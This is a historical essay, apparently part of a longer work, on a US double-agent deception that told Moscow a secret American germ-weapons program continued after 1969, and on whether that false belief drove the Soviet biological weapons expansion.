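Joseph Cassidy was an Army sergeant who pretended to be a traitor. Ramsay writes in *Cold War Stories* that the FBI arranged for him to meet a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. Dmitri Polyakov was an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who secretly worked for the Americans. Blakemore writes that the material he gave them filled 25 file drawers. Polyakov's reports to Moscow would have carried more weight than Cassidy's, because the GRU had much more reason to be wary of an American selling secrets than of its own officer.

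The journalist David Wise told Cassidy's story in his 2000 book *Cassidy's Run*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Cassidy gave his handlers a mixture of genuine and fake nerve-gas data to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons program. A secret Pentagon committee weighed each item before he passed it on, according to Kirkus Reviews. The genuine data earned the handlers' trust, which made the fake data credible. The operation, code-named Shocker, exposed ten Soviet spies, and two FBI agents died during it. Wise's publisher, Penguin Random House, says the ploy could have spurred Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas.

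The biological part began more modestly, with a lie about the details of a program that the United States still had. According to Wellerstein's account of Leitenberg's talk, the Soviets had observed an American test of a biological agent near Johnston Island in the Pacific. The Army and the FBI decided to have a double agent report that the test had involved a different biological agent, to confuse Soviet scientists about which ones the Americans had chosen.

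After November 1969 there was no longer an offensive program to protect, but the messages now claimed that the United States was secretly keeping one. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that the rest of the government neither supervised it nor knew about it. Neither he nor Wellerstein explains why the operators did this. The operators may have wanted to keep the channel open, since a spy who has reported on a weapon for years loses his value when the weapon disappears. The FBI and the Army were privately telling Moscow that the program continued, while the president was telling it publicly that the program had ended.

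The deception came to light by accident when, according to Leitenberg's slides, the FBI briefed a group at the State Department in mid-1971. Negotiations with Moscow to limit strategic nuclear weapons were well advanced, and one person at the briefing saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy. The CIA then learned of it too, and the operation ended that summer. In his testimony to Congress, Leitenberg instead dates the discovery to early 1971 and the shutdown to the middle of the year. If that is right, the operation may have continued for some months after White House staff knew about it. On either account, the false messages overlapped with the talks on the BWC, because the Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a separate biological treaty in March 1971.

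Henry Kissinger had signed the secret order that ended offensive work. He also chaired the committee that was supposed to oversee all American covert operations, except for some run by the FBI. This exception may explain why he did not know about the deception.

It is not clear how the agencies ended the deception. Leitenberg asks in his slides whether they sent Moscow a final message and, if so, what it could have said. Wellerstein argues that few intelligence officers would believe a rival who announced that some of their information was fabricated. If the agents stopped mentioning the subject, the old reports stayed in Soviet files, contradicted only by Nixon's public statements, which the reports had already called a lie.

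The episode then received little attention for almost twenty years. When Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, he made a remark that prompted the CIA to study what the Soviets had thought after 1969, and the study drew attention to the operation again.

The published accounts disagree about several details.

| Account | Agent | Dates | Subject of the false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise's book, as described by Publishers Weekly, Kirkus Reviews and Penguin Random House | Cassidy | From 1959, for 21, 22 or 23 years | Nerve gas |
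| Garthoff | Polyakov, among others | After Nixon's renunciation | A secret biological program |
| CISSM | Polyakov and others | Chemical part in 1964; whole effort about 1965 to mid-1971 | Both |
| Leitenberg | An unnamed double agent | 1965 to mid-1971 | Both |
| Wellerstein | An unnamed double agent | Late 1960s to early 1970s | The Pacific test, then a continuing program |

Most of the starting dates are compatible. Cassidy met his first Soviet contact in 1959, and the Army and FBI could easily have spent five years building up his credibility before using him for deception. It is less clear who delivered the false biological messages. Wise's book is about nerve gas, according to its publisher and reviewers, so it does not confirm that Cassidy told the Soviets about a secret germ program. Garthoff and Leitenberg both connect that claim with Polyakov, but later retellings often merge the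 two men's stories.

One such retelling also has a problem with dates. Ramsay reprints a newsletter's report of a 2001 conference at Princeton where Garthoff discussed Cassidy's operation. According to the report, the deception may have led Moscow to believe that the United States was secretly violating the BWC. But the messages stopped in 1971, before the treaty opened for signature in April 1972, so they could not have described a violation. Soviet officials would have had to assume that the program they had heard about continued after the signing.

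The most cautious judgment is in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book. The book calls the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States", and the summary adds that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Reinforcement fits the order of events better than the idea that the FBI planted the belief, because Soviet officials already knew of a real American program and had many reasons to doubt Nixon.

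If Polyakov passed on the false claim of a secret American biological program, it presumably reached his superiors in the GRU. Nobody has traced it further. Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available Politburo documents or in any version of the 1971 memorandum, and none of his informants had heard of it. Its absence from the Politburo documents proves little, because they date from 1986 to 1992. The informants might not have heard of it either way, since a spy service would not normally tell laboratory directors what its agents had reported. Its absence from the memorandum is stronger evidence, because the people who wrote it had every reason to mention a secret American program. But the surviving versions are secondhand. Pasechnik, for example, never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

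### The toxins that the CIA kept

In 1975 the American public learned that part of the government had disobeyed Nixon. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church held hearings that September on about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom, which CIA staff had kept in a Washington laboratory after the president ordered the destruction of toxin weapons in February 1970. The amount was useful for assassination but far too small for war. The committee heard that officials well below the agency's director had decided to keep the toxins.

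This revelation was better evidence than anything in the military journals for anyone in Moscow who wanted to argue that the Americans were cheating. It was true, the CIA's director had confirmed it publicly, and it came six months after the BWC took effect. How Soviet officials interpreted it is unknown. Neither Leitenberg's testimony nor Zilinskas's paper on Soviet motives mentions the affair, and the two examples Zilinskas quotes from the retired generals' 1977 article come from Pentagon budget papers. The revelation also came almost four years after the Soviet expansion began, so at most it helped sustain an existing belief.

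A careful Soviet analyst could have concluded that the American program had ended. The Senate had found and publicized a few grams of toxin in a CIA laboratory, so the United States would have had great difficulty hiding an entire weapons program from it. But someone in Moscow would have had to understand how Congress worked and have a reason to make this argument.

### Briefings, exaggeration and secrecy

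Most people in the Soviet program heard from the KGB only the conclusion that the American program continued, and never saw an American journal article or an agent's report about American weapons. Every institute had two KGB departments, which controlled security, records and all communications. According to CISSM, the officers who gave Biopreparat's scientists their "threat briefings" never presented evidence.

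Scientists at the Ministry of Defense's institutes heard about the BWC, but they were also assured that the Americans were ignoring it and that their own job was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat's scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks. Scientists could therefore read about the treaty in *Pravda* without learning that it banned their work.

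Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he had strongly believed in the American program until he visited the United States in 1991. He had defected by the time of the interview and had an interest in seeming deceived rather than complicit. According to Wellerstein, Leitenberg has also warned that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not. But if Alibek was telling the truth, the belief was sincere even among the people who managed the Soviet program.

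Soviet generals and politicians heard about the American threat mainly from the GRU. Zilinskas writes that in many known cases the GRU gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American military strength. The General Staff passed them to the Politburo, which then paid for the weapons that the generals and the arms industry wanted. The American Air Force's missile estimates in 1960 were similarly inflated, but the Army, Navy and CIA had circulated lower estimates within the government, and a president could compare them. Vitaly Tsygichko, a former Soviet military analyst, told American interviewers that the Politburo under Brezhnev let the General Staff both define threats and choose weapons, and that nobody seriously challenged the obvious conflicts of interest.

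The known cases of GRU exaggeration that Zilinskas cites concern American military power in general. He infers that the GRU also exaggerated the threat from American biological weapons, but he cites no GRU report about them. The inference is reasonable because the GRU behaved so consistently, but it does not show whether GRU analysts invented a secret American program or repeated what Polyakov and others had told them.

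The claim eventually reached Gorbachev in May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defense industry, sent him a three-page memorandum about the Soviet program. According to Leitenberg's slides, the memorandum included some disinformation and the claim that the United States was doing the same thing. When Western leaders pressed Gorbachev that year, he denied having a program and said he had heard that they had one. He may have believed Zaikov, or he may only have wanted a reply.

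Extreme secrecy kept people from comparing what they knew. The Soviet biological weapons program was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Between 1969 and 1971, very few officers and officials held the "F" clearance that gave full access. Vector, one of Biopreparat's main institutes, eventually had a staff of 4,200, of whom 30 had this clearance. By 1990, according to Leitenberg, only four people at the top of the government knew everything about the program: Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defense minister and the head of the KGB.

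To challenge a briefing, an official needed to know about both the Soviet program and what Soviet spies had found in the United States. The scientists knew about the program but saw no raw intelligence. Soviet diplomats and academic experts on America might have recognized that the claim of a continuing American program was unlikely, but most of them had no idea that anyone was using it to justify an arsenal. Even Soviet military planners may not have known about the Soviet program. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed many of them for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy. The words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in it, though some planners may have known about the program and said nothing.

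### What senior intelligence officers knew

Zilinskas argues that the most senior KGB and GRU officers had the raw intelligence and so must have known that the United States had given up its weapons, even if they did not tell lower-ranking soldiers and civilian decision-makers.

Zilinskas's argument is more convincing for the 1980s than for 1971, because it leaves out the possibility that the raw intelligence was itself misleading. In 1971 that intelligence included the FBI's false messages, delivered by agents whom the GRU had trusted for years. The Americans had also not finished destroying their stocks. A conscientious officer who weighed all this could have reported in good faith, but wrongly, that the program was probably continuing.

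The American deception became a weaker excuse for the Soviet belief every year after it stopped. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where germ weapons work could have been going on between 1971 and 1992. Alibek told Frontline that the intelligence services had no information about any sites except the old ones, which he found abandoned. Soviet spies had stolen the design of the atomic bomb from a heavily guarded laboratory, so their failure to find a single germ weapons plant in two decades was a reason to doubt that any existed. Someone determined to believe in the program could still have attributed that failure to good American security. But the KGB was briefing scientists as if the matter were settled, and by then its senior officers must have known how little evidence they had.

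Some officials seem to have stopped caring whether the claim was true. Alibek was one of the Soviet visitors to the former American facilities in 1991, and part of the group came from the 15th Directorate, Biopreparat's military supervisor. He told Frontline that the directorate's chief, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, warned his subordinates that he would fire them if they found no evidence of an offensive program. Alibek is the only source for this, and he had by then fallen out with the people he was describing. If he is right, the general had already decided what the report should conclude, and the visit served to protect the belief instead of testing it.

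## Did the false belief cause the Soviet expansion?

*Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir (Alibek and Handelman 1999), describes a similar instruction from Yuri Kalinin, the director of Biopreparat. On the eve of the 1991 visit, Kalinin told one of the delegates to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever the group saw there. Soviet officials could have found this claim useful without believing it, so their repeating it does not show that it caused the expansion. The historians who know the case best disagree about its effect. They are partly answering different questions, because the belief had several sources besides the FBI and Army deception and could have mattered even if the deception did not.

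### Did the American deception matter?

Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials, and senior scientists and managers from the weapons program. The Central Committee papers he had seen begin only in 1986, so his conclusion rests almost entirely on these interviews.

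The people who could best have explained the decision died before historians could ask them. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who lobbied for the expansion, and General Yefim Smirnov, who promoted it inside the military, were dead by the end of 1989. The officials Leitenberg met said they had never heard of the deception, but they could not say what had persuaded these three men. Their testimony makes it unlikely that the false reports were a major theme of Soviet discussions, since a decisive piece of intelligence would probably have become widely known within the program. It does not rule out that a few officers read such a report in 1970.

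Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas leaves more room for an effect. The Bangor Daily News quoted it in 2012 as saying that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. In its own, stronger summary, the newspaper said that Soviet officials appeared, at a minimum, to have made more of their anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same. This is compatible with what Leitenberg told Congress, because a government that has already decided to break a treaty may still base how much of one weapon it makes on what it thinks its rival is making. But the newspaper cited no Soviet order or production figure connecting the anthrax increase to a report about the United States.

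Garthoff connects the deception with the Soviet leadership's later move, in January 1973, to intensify its biological weapons work. The false messages had stopped about eighteen months earlier. The old reports could still have influenced Soviet leaders, because the Americans may never have withdrawn them, but the long gap weakens the case for a connection.

### What the order of events allows

Other sources also give 1973 as an important year. Alibek and Handelman write that Ovchinnikov appealed to the Ministry of Defense in 1972 and that a secret Brezhnev decree launched the new program in 1973. Zilinskas quotes the current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who lists three joint decrees of the party and the government, the first in 1973. The leaders most likely approved the expansion in principle at the end of 1971, the date with the most support, and issued detailed orders in 1973.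 If so, Alibek and Handelman's date for the appeal is too late.

At the end of 1971, an official could still have been honestly mistaken about a secret American program. By January 1973, the Americans had destroyed their stocks, and the Soviet health minister had toured the former American laboratories. Leaders who acted in 1973 because they believed in a secret program had either ignored newer evidence or never received it.

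The dates also affect the main rival explanation, that Soviet leaders wanted to exploit genetic engineering. Baev, one of the scientists who signed the 1971 memorandum to the Central Committee, dated the start of genetic engineering to American papers of 1972 and 1973. At the end of 1971, then, Ovchinnikov was promoting a technique that he predicted but that did not yet exist. An official deciding whether to fund it would have had little to go on except trust in him and fear of what the Americans might do with it. By 1973 the technique existed, and the case for it depended less on the American threat.

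In August 1967, a secret Soviet decree ordered preparations to match an American program that did exist, but the Soviet program stagnated. This suggests that fear of an American program was not enough by itself to cause the later expansion. The comparison is rough, because the decree also covered chemical weapons and its text remains secret.

### Zilinskas's six factors

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision. The American deception is not one of them, and only one refers directly to a supposed American program. The table gives each factor and an assessment of whether it would still have applied if Soviet leaders had known that the Americans had stopped.

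| Factor | Would it have applied without the false belief? |
|---|---|
| The old program, dating from 1928, supplied institutes, staff and advocates | Yes |
| A large civilian microbiology industry could serve as cover | Yes |
| Leading scientists told the Politburo that the country needed the new biotechnology to answer similar American efforts | Only in part: they would still have wanted the money, but would have lost one of their arguments |
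| The military wanted any new technology that the West developed | Mostly: American genetics was real, even though the weapons were not |
| The General Staff thought the weapons would strengthen its position against the United States and China | Yes |
| The program could stay secret, so the weapons would come as a surprise | Yes, and the surprise would have been greater |

Most of these factors did not depend on the false belief, but counting them does not show how much each one mattered. The first two made the expansion possible but gave no reason to want it. If the leadership hesitated mainly over whether the weapons were worth the money, the scientists' warning about the Americans could have mattered more than all the other factors.

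The Soviet military's habit of copying the West is the hardest factor to separate from the belief. Former Soviet planners told American interviewers that Soviet advances were mostly "reactive and imitative." General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, called chemical weapons a secondary means of war, yet said that the Soviet Union could not concede American superiority in them and matched every American type. A military with this habit would build germ weapons if it thought the Americans had them, even if it saw little use for them. If it had known that the Americans had none, it would have had nothing to match. The Soviet program did copy the United States, but Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American program before 1969.

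China gave the General Staff a reason to expand the program that had nothing to do with American weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Danilevich said that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed expected China to be the target, but none had the clearance to know. Expert accounts of the target also conflict. Wellerstein, reporting on a talk by Leitenberg in 2012, wrote that the Soviets apparently had no plans to use the weapons on the Chinese. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that Europe and China must have been the targets, because the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States. Alibek describes being asked in 1988 to help prepare germ weapons for long-range missiles, but Leitenberg thinks that project never produced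 a weapon.

The Soviet program could not strike the continental United States, which made it an odd response to an American threat. Its secrecy made it odder, because a germ arsenal could deter an American germ attack only if the Americans knew about it. Zilinskas notes that by hiding the program, Moscow gave up deterrence and gained surprise. A frightened government might still have built the weapons secretly as insurance, particularly after signing a treaty that forbade them. But the Soviet Union could already retaliate against any American attack with nuclear missiles, so deterrence seems a weak explanation for a program of this size.

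Brezhnev may also have seen an opportunity. Zilinskas quotes him as telling the Politburo in 1971, in defense of better relations with Washington, that communists would "have to string along with the capitalists for a while." The military build-up would continue, so that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could return to a more aggressive foreign policy. A secret weapon that the United States had just given up would fit this plan well. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, described Soviet policy on the treaty as cynical deception. On this account, Nixon's renunciation encouraged the Soviet expansion because at least some Soviet leaders believed it was sincere.

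### How Ovchinnikov and Smirnov used the alleged American effort

Ovchinnikov had reasons to want a weapons program apart from its military use. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and then Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, until 1964. Scientists depended on the state for nearly everything, and the state paid most readily for defense. Several of the scientists interviewed for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and direct money to people he favored. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

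Ovchinnikov was unusually well placed to make the offer. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He advised both the Politburo and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production. Alibek and Handelman write that he gave private lectures on genetics to Brezhnev and his aides.

According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modeled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons program. The 1938 date is almost certainly wrong, because chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission only that December. Pasechnik knew of the memorandum only from friends, who told him that Ovchinnikov had called the new biology vital to national defense and asked for large, long-term funding. If Ovchinnikov also warned about what the Pentagon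 might do with genetic engineering, as Zilinskas suggests, he was making a prediction, not reporting a secret program.

Ovchinnikov also may not have needed the false claim that the Americans were already building such weapons. Western biologists were ahead, and Alibek and Handelman write that even the most skeptical commander would have agreed that it was dangerous "to be behind the West in anything." In 1971 Ovchinnikov could reasonably have warned that the Americans were able to build such weapons.

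Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the Soviet biological weapons program since the 1950s, needed the belief in a secret American program more. According to Domaradskij, one faction in the Ministry of Defense thought that the Soviet program had not solved its technical problems and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The American renunciation helped these critics because it was partly based on the view that the weapons had little military use. They could argue that if the richest military power in the world had dropped germ weapons after 25 years, the Soviet Union could too.

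The American decision to stop was an argument for closing the Soviet program. Smirnov could answer that the Americans had lied about stopping, which would make their decision an argument for enlarging the Soviet program instead. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably did say this, but has no record of what Smirnov told his colleagues.

Zilinskas is also inconsistent about how much opposition Smirnov faced. He describes senior officers who wanted to end the program and says a report of American work could have persuaded them. Yet in his list of six factors he writes that there was probably no opposition to new weapons based on biotechnology. Both statements could be true if the officers disliked the old weapons and welcomed the promised ones. In that case the false claim did little, because genetic engineering alone would have satisfied them. Alibek and Handelman also describe resistance, from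 generals who were hard to convince and wanted weapons that exploded.

Smirnov's sincerity matters less than whether his listeners believed him. Even if he knew that the American program had ended, he could still have caused the expansion by persuading colleagues who did not know, and their false belief would then have been a cause. If his colleagues had already decided to expand for other reasons, the American threat only gave them a justification to put on record.

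In one later episode, officials used the claim after seeing strong evidence against it. When the Soviet delegation returned from the United States at the end of 1991, Alibek was convinced there was no American program. He and Handelman write that Kalinin then helped prepare a summary, attached to the delegation's report, saying the visit had proved there was one. The 15th Directorate added a recommendation to continue offensive research. By their account, Kalinin wanted to preserve his organization under the new Russian government, and a supposed American threat was his best argument. Yeltsin banned offensive work in April 1992 anyway. Alibek had quarreled bitterly with Kalinin, so his account of Kalinin's motives needs caution.

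The claim also helped staff the program. In 1975 a KGB officer told Alibek, then 25, that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the Americans had signed it and were lying. Alibek found this easy to believe after years of being taught that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country. He says the five-minute conversation was the only time in his career that an official raised a question of ethics. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and needed them to think the work was justified, so the belief could have helped sustain the expansion even if it had no part in starting it.

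### What would Soviet leaders have done if they had known the truth?

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons program in 1928, long before the United States had any such weapons. Leitenberg points out that no other country had a program at the time, and that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy. The program survived Stalin's purges, a world war and the ruin of Soviet genetics. If Soviet leaders had learned in 1971 that the Americans had truly stopped, they would have had little reason to destroy what they had, particularly since nobody would inspect them.

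Knowing that their rival had no program could even have made the weapons more attractive to Soviet leaders, because a country without a program would be less likely to anticipate new Soviet weapons or prepare defenses against them. If Soviet leaders valued this advantage more than mutual restraint, they were like the government in the earlier worked example that races whatever its rival does, and correcting their belief would not have changed their choice.

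If Soviet leaders had believed that the Americans had abandoned germ weapons, they would probably still have violated the BWC, but their secret program might have stayed modest instead of becoming the largest in the world. In 1971 it was small and had powerful critics, whose case would have been much stronger if everyone had accepted that the Americans gave up the weapons partly because they were of little use. Since Brezhnev left such questions to the Ministry of Defense, an argument among a few generals could have decided the outcome. The main reason to doubt that the program would have stayed modest is Ovchinnikov's influence, because he could have kept asking for money to catch up with Western biology.

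The truth would have mattered less each year. By the 1980s Biopreparat had its own institutes, budget and careers to protect. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that there was no serious American program after 1969, and that they kept up the fiction to give their subordinates a sense of urgency. He inferred this because Soviet intelligence had failed to find any evidence of one. He was nineteen when Nixon made the announcement, so he is a poor witness to what officials thought in 1969. If he is right about the later period, senior officials continued the Soviet program for years knowing there was no serious American one.

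### A race with only one runner

Until 1969 the American and Soviet programs were in real competition. After Alibek defected, he compared notes with Bill Patrick, who had led weapons development at Fort Detrick, the main American laboratory. They found that the two countries had sometimes run similar experiments less than a year apart. Alibek suspected a spy was the reason, though Patrick said nobody he worked with had ever suspected one.

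After 1969 the Soviet Union was racing alone. Alibek writes that he learned on the 1991 visit that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had about two thousand. The United States and its allies did not respond to the expansion because they had no clear view of it until Pasechnik defected. Even then they did not resume making germ weapons, which they had already judged unnecessary.

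This makes the Soviet case unlike the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side's build-up gives the other a reason to continue. The United States never responded with a program that would have made the false belief true, probably in part because the Soviet program was secret. If the Soviet Union had expanded openly, some Americans would surely have demanded a new American program, and the KGB's briefings might have become accurate.

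Historians would normally judge a race by checking whether one country's spending rises after the other's, but they also lack that evidence here because only one country was racing. American offensive spending stopped and Soviet spending went up, the opposite of what a reaction to real American activity would produce. The pattern fits a reaction to imagined activity, but it fits a program driven by opportunity or by its own bureaucracy just as well. Wellerstein considered the last possibility, that scientists and generals kept the program going for the money, and found it appealing but not quite logical. It more plausibly explains why the program lasted than why the leadership approved it.

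### What the closed archives could show

The main documents on the 1971 decision remain secret, and Zilinskas does not expect the Ministry of Defense to open its archives while Vladimir Putin or leaders like him remain in power. The best collection outside Russia came from Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, and is now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to the National Security Archive, it covers key arms decisions of the 1980s, so it shows how leaders dealt with a program they had inherited but does not explain why their predecessors enlarged it.

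Three sets of Russian records would help most. The Central Committee's files should contain Ovchinnikov's memorandum, the 1971 edict and any papers submitted with them, which would show whether anyone cited a continuing American program. The General Staff's records might show who opposed Smirnov, what they said, and whether they changed their minds after hearing about the Americans. GRU files could show what Polyakov and other agents reported, how much their superiors trusted it, and who received it. American records of what the FBI and the Army sent would let historians trace a particular false statement into a Soviet document.

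Even a memorandum that cited a secret American program would leave some doubt, because officials who wanted money had reason to mention one whether or not they believed in it. The GRU's internal assessments would be better evidence. If its analysts privately doubted the American program while their chiefs reported it to the General Staff as fact, the chiefs were using a claim they had reason to distrust. If the analysts believed it too, and their reports reached the officers who had wanted to close the Soviet program, the case that the false belief helped cause the expansion would be much stronger.

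## What could have corrected the belief, and why did it not?

People in Moscow could have found out that the belief in a secret American program was false, whatever it contributed to the Soviet expansion. The Americans destroyed their weapons in public, let a Soviet minister into a former weapons laboratory in 1972, and showed a Soviet delegation the main sites of the old program in 1991. Soviet spies found no new site in two decades. Yet Zilinskas notes that Russian officials still maintain that the program continued.

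### The destruction of the American weapons

The reporters who watched the Army dispose of its biological weapons could confirm that the declared stocks were gone, but not that the Army had declared everything.

Soviet specialists had another reason to be unimpressed. A government can reassure a rival with a costly signal, an act that a state with hidden hostile plans would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Scrapping a fleet of bombers is such a signal because replacing it takes years. Germ weapons are much easier to replace, because a country that keeps its cultures and fermenters can grow more. The Soviet Union planned on this basis, and Leitenberg writes that its standby plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. An officer who had helped plan those plants would not have seen the loss of a stockpile as much of a sacrifice.

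The Americans also closed the laboratories and turned most of the buildings at Fort Detrick over to the National Cancer Institute. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, according to Alibek and Handelman. This was a better signal, since a scattered workforce is hard to reassemble. But Soviet observers also noticed that a small Army medical unit had started work there, that it seemed to grow every year, and that former weapons scientists such as Bill Patrick had joined it. The unit was the Army's defensive institute, and Nixon's order allowed its work.

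American openness did less to correct the belief than one might expect. Americans can freely accuse their government, so a foreign reader can find an American source for almost any suspicion. Alibek recalls that press reports and transcripts of congressional hearings strengthened Soviet suspicions, because some prominent Americans thought the program continued. Some accused the CIA of still stockpiling biological agents. The CIA denied it, but Alibek says he and his colleagues did not believe such denials. The CIA had in fact kept a few grams of toxin.

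### Petrovsky's visit in 1972

In August 1972, four months after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, Health Minister Boris Petrovsky led a team of four Soviet officials through former weapons laboratories that the cancer institute was taking over. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that Petrovsky later complained of the visit's "superficiality."

Petrovsky's complaint was partly fair. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. The laboratory would have been empty whether the weapons work had ended or moved elsewhere. Soviet officials said they suspected that a university or a drug company had taken over the work, and nothing at Fort Detrick could have shown the visitors whether that was true.

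The visitors were also an odd choice if Moscow wanted an answer. Zilinskas does not say whether Petrovsky knew about the Soviet program, although institutes under his ministry took part in it. If he did not, he probably had little idea what to look for. If he did, he had good reason not to press for a longer visit, because the Americans might have asked for one in return. What he told his colleagues in Moscow is unknown.

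### Why finding nothing may not reassure

Soviet spies could look for a hidden program without an invitation, but according to Leitenberg they never found where it might be. In October 1991, when American and Soviet officials met in Moscow to arrange a visit to the United States, the Soviet side named the sites that worried it. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) lists four. Fort Detrick, the Dugway test range in Utah and the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas had been part of the old program, which Nixon had ended more than twenty years earlier. The fourth site was a Pennsylvania contractor that made vaccines for the military. If Soviet intelligence had known of a secret plant, the Soviet side had reason to name it at that meeting, unless doing so would have exposed a spy.

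The less likely a search is to find a real program, the less an empty result should reassure anyone. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is hiding a program, and a search would catch a real one 20 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, 50 rivals have a program, and the search exposes 10 of them and misses 40. It also finds nothing in the 50 cases without a program. The program therefore exists in 40 of the 90 cases where the search finds nothing. After an empty search, the official should still think there is about a 44 percent chance of a program.

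If the search would catch a real program 95 percent of the time, it misses 2.5 of the 50 cases in which one exists. A program therefore exists in 2.5 of the 52.5 cases where the search finds nothing, or about 5 percent. The table also covers a moderately reliable search and an official who starts out more suspicious.

| Chance that the search would catch a real program | Belief after finding nothing, starting from 50% | Belief after finding nothing, starting from 90% |
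|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

In the earlier worked example, the government held back only if it put the chance that its rival was racing below one third. A search that finds nothing would bring an official who starts at 50 percent below that threshold only if it had a better than even chance of detecting a real program. For an official who starts at 90 percent, the chance of detection would have to be above about 94 percent.

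Soviet intelligence chiefs had some reason to discount their failure to find an American biological weapons program. Their own country was hiding 40 to 50 facilities from the CIA, so they knew that a determined government could conceal one. But they also had reason to think that they could detect an American program. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former general in the Soviet security service, wrote in his memoirs that secret American material on bacteriological weapons had regularly reached Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s, when the program existed. The service should therefore have taken its later failure seriously as evidence that the program had ended.

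The passage of time should also have weakened the belief. If each year of spying had a separate 20 percent chance of finding a real program, twenty years of finding nothing would lower a belief of 50 percent to about 1 percent. This assumes that a program missed one year might be found the next. Someone who thinks the Americans have hidden the program where Soviet spies never look will expect every search to fail for the same reason, so twenty years of failed searches would give that person little more evidence against it than one.

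Senior intelligence officers knew that the searches had found nothing, but the scientists, who most needed to know this, heard only the KGB's briefings. Even Alibek, the second most senior official in Biopreparat, heard no specific evidence about American sites until the GRU briefed his delegation in late 1991. The officer showed them satellite photographs, pointed out a round building at Fort Detrick that resembled a test chamber, and described signs that weapons containers were moving at Pine Bluff. The briefing stunned Alibek. He did not regret having pushed to close the Soviet program, but he wondered whether Kalinin had been right after all to preserve its capacity for research and production.

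### Why Moscow could not accept inspections

Inspectors inside a building are much more likely to recognize a weapons program than satellites or spies outside it are. The Soviet Union could probably have inspected American laboratories if it had been willing to open its own, but it had a secret program to protect.

In the worked example, learning the truth about the rival before choosing was worth 1.2 to the government. Suppose it could learn this only through a mutual inspection, and that exposing its own program would be a loss of 5. It would refuse the inspection even if it sincerely feared the rival. A government that builds weapons because it fears a rival's secret program therefore gives itself a reason to reject the inspections that could show the fear is mistaken, and that reason gets stronger as its program grows.

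*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a debate inside the Soviet government in January 1990 that shows officials making this calculation. The Foreign Ministry sent fifteen officials a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk anthrax release and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that any exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the language as "unfortunate ambiguous wording." Yazov was protecting the Soviet secret, and he does not seem to have been interested in the information the Soviet Union might have received in return.

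The United States, which had nothing comparable to hide, could have opened its sites without asking for anything in return. The 1972 tour was a small step toward this. One-sided openness risks revealing how a country plans to defend itself, and Congress might reasonably ask why the Soviet Union should get access without giving any. Governments also doubted that inspections would work. Even the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet meant to alert the public to Soviet violations, called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable."

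### The visits of 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in late 1989 partly removed the Soviet reason for refusing, because the secret was already leaking. Hoffman dates the joint American and British protest to 14 May 1990, which is more convincing than Leitenberg's mid-March because it relies on notes taken by the Soviet diplomat who received the protest. Hoffman's date means the two governments took more than six months to confront Moscow.

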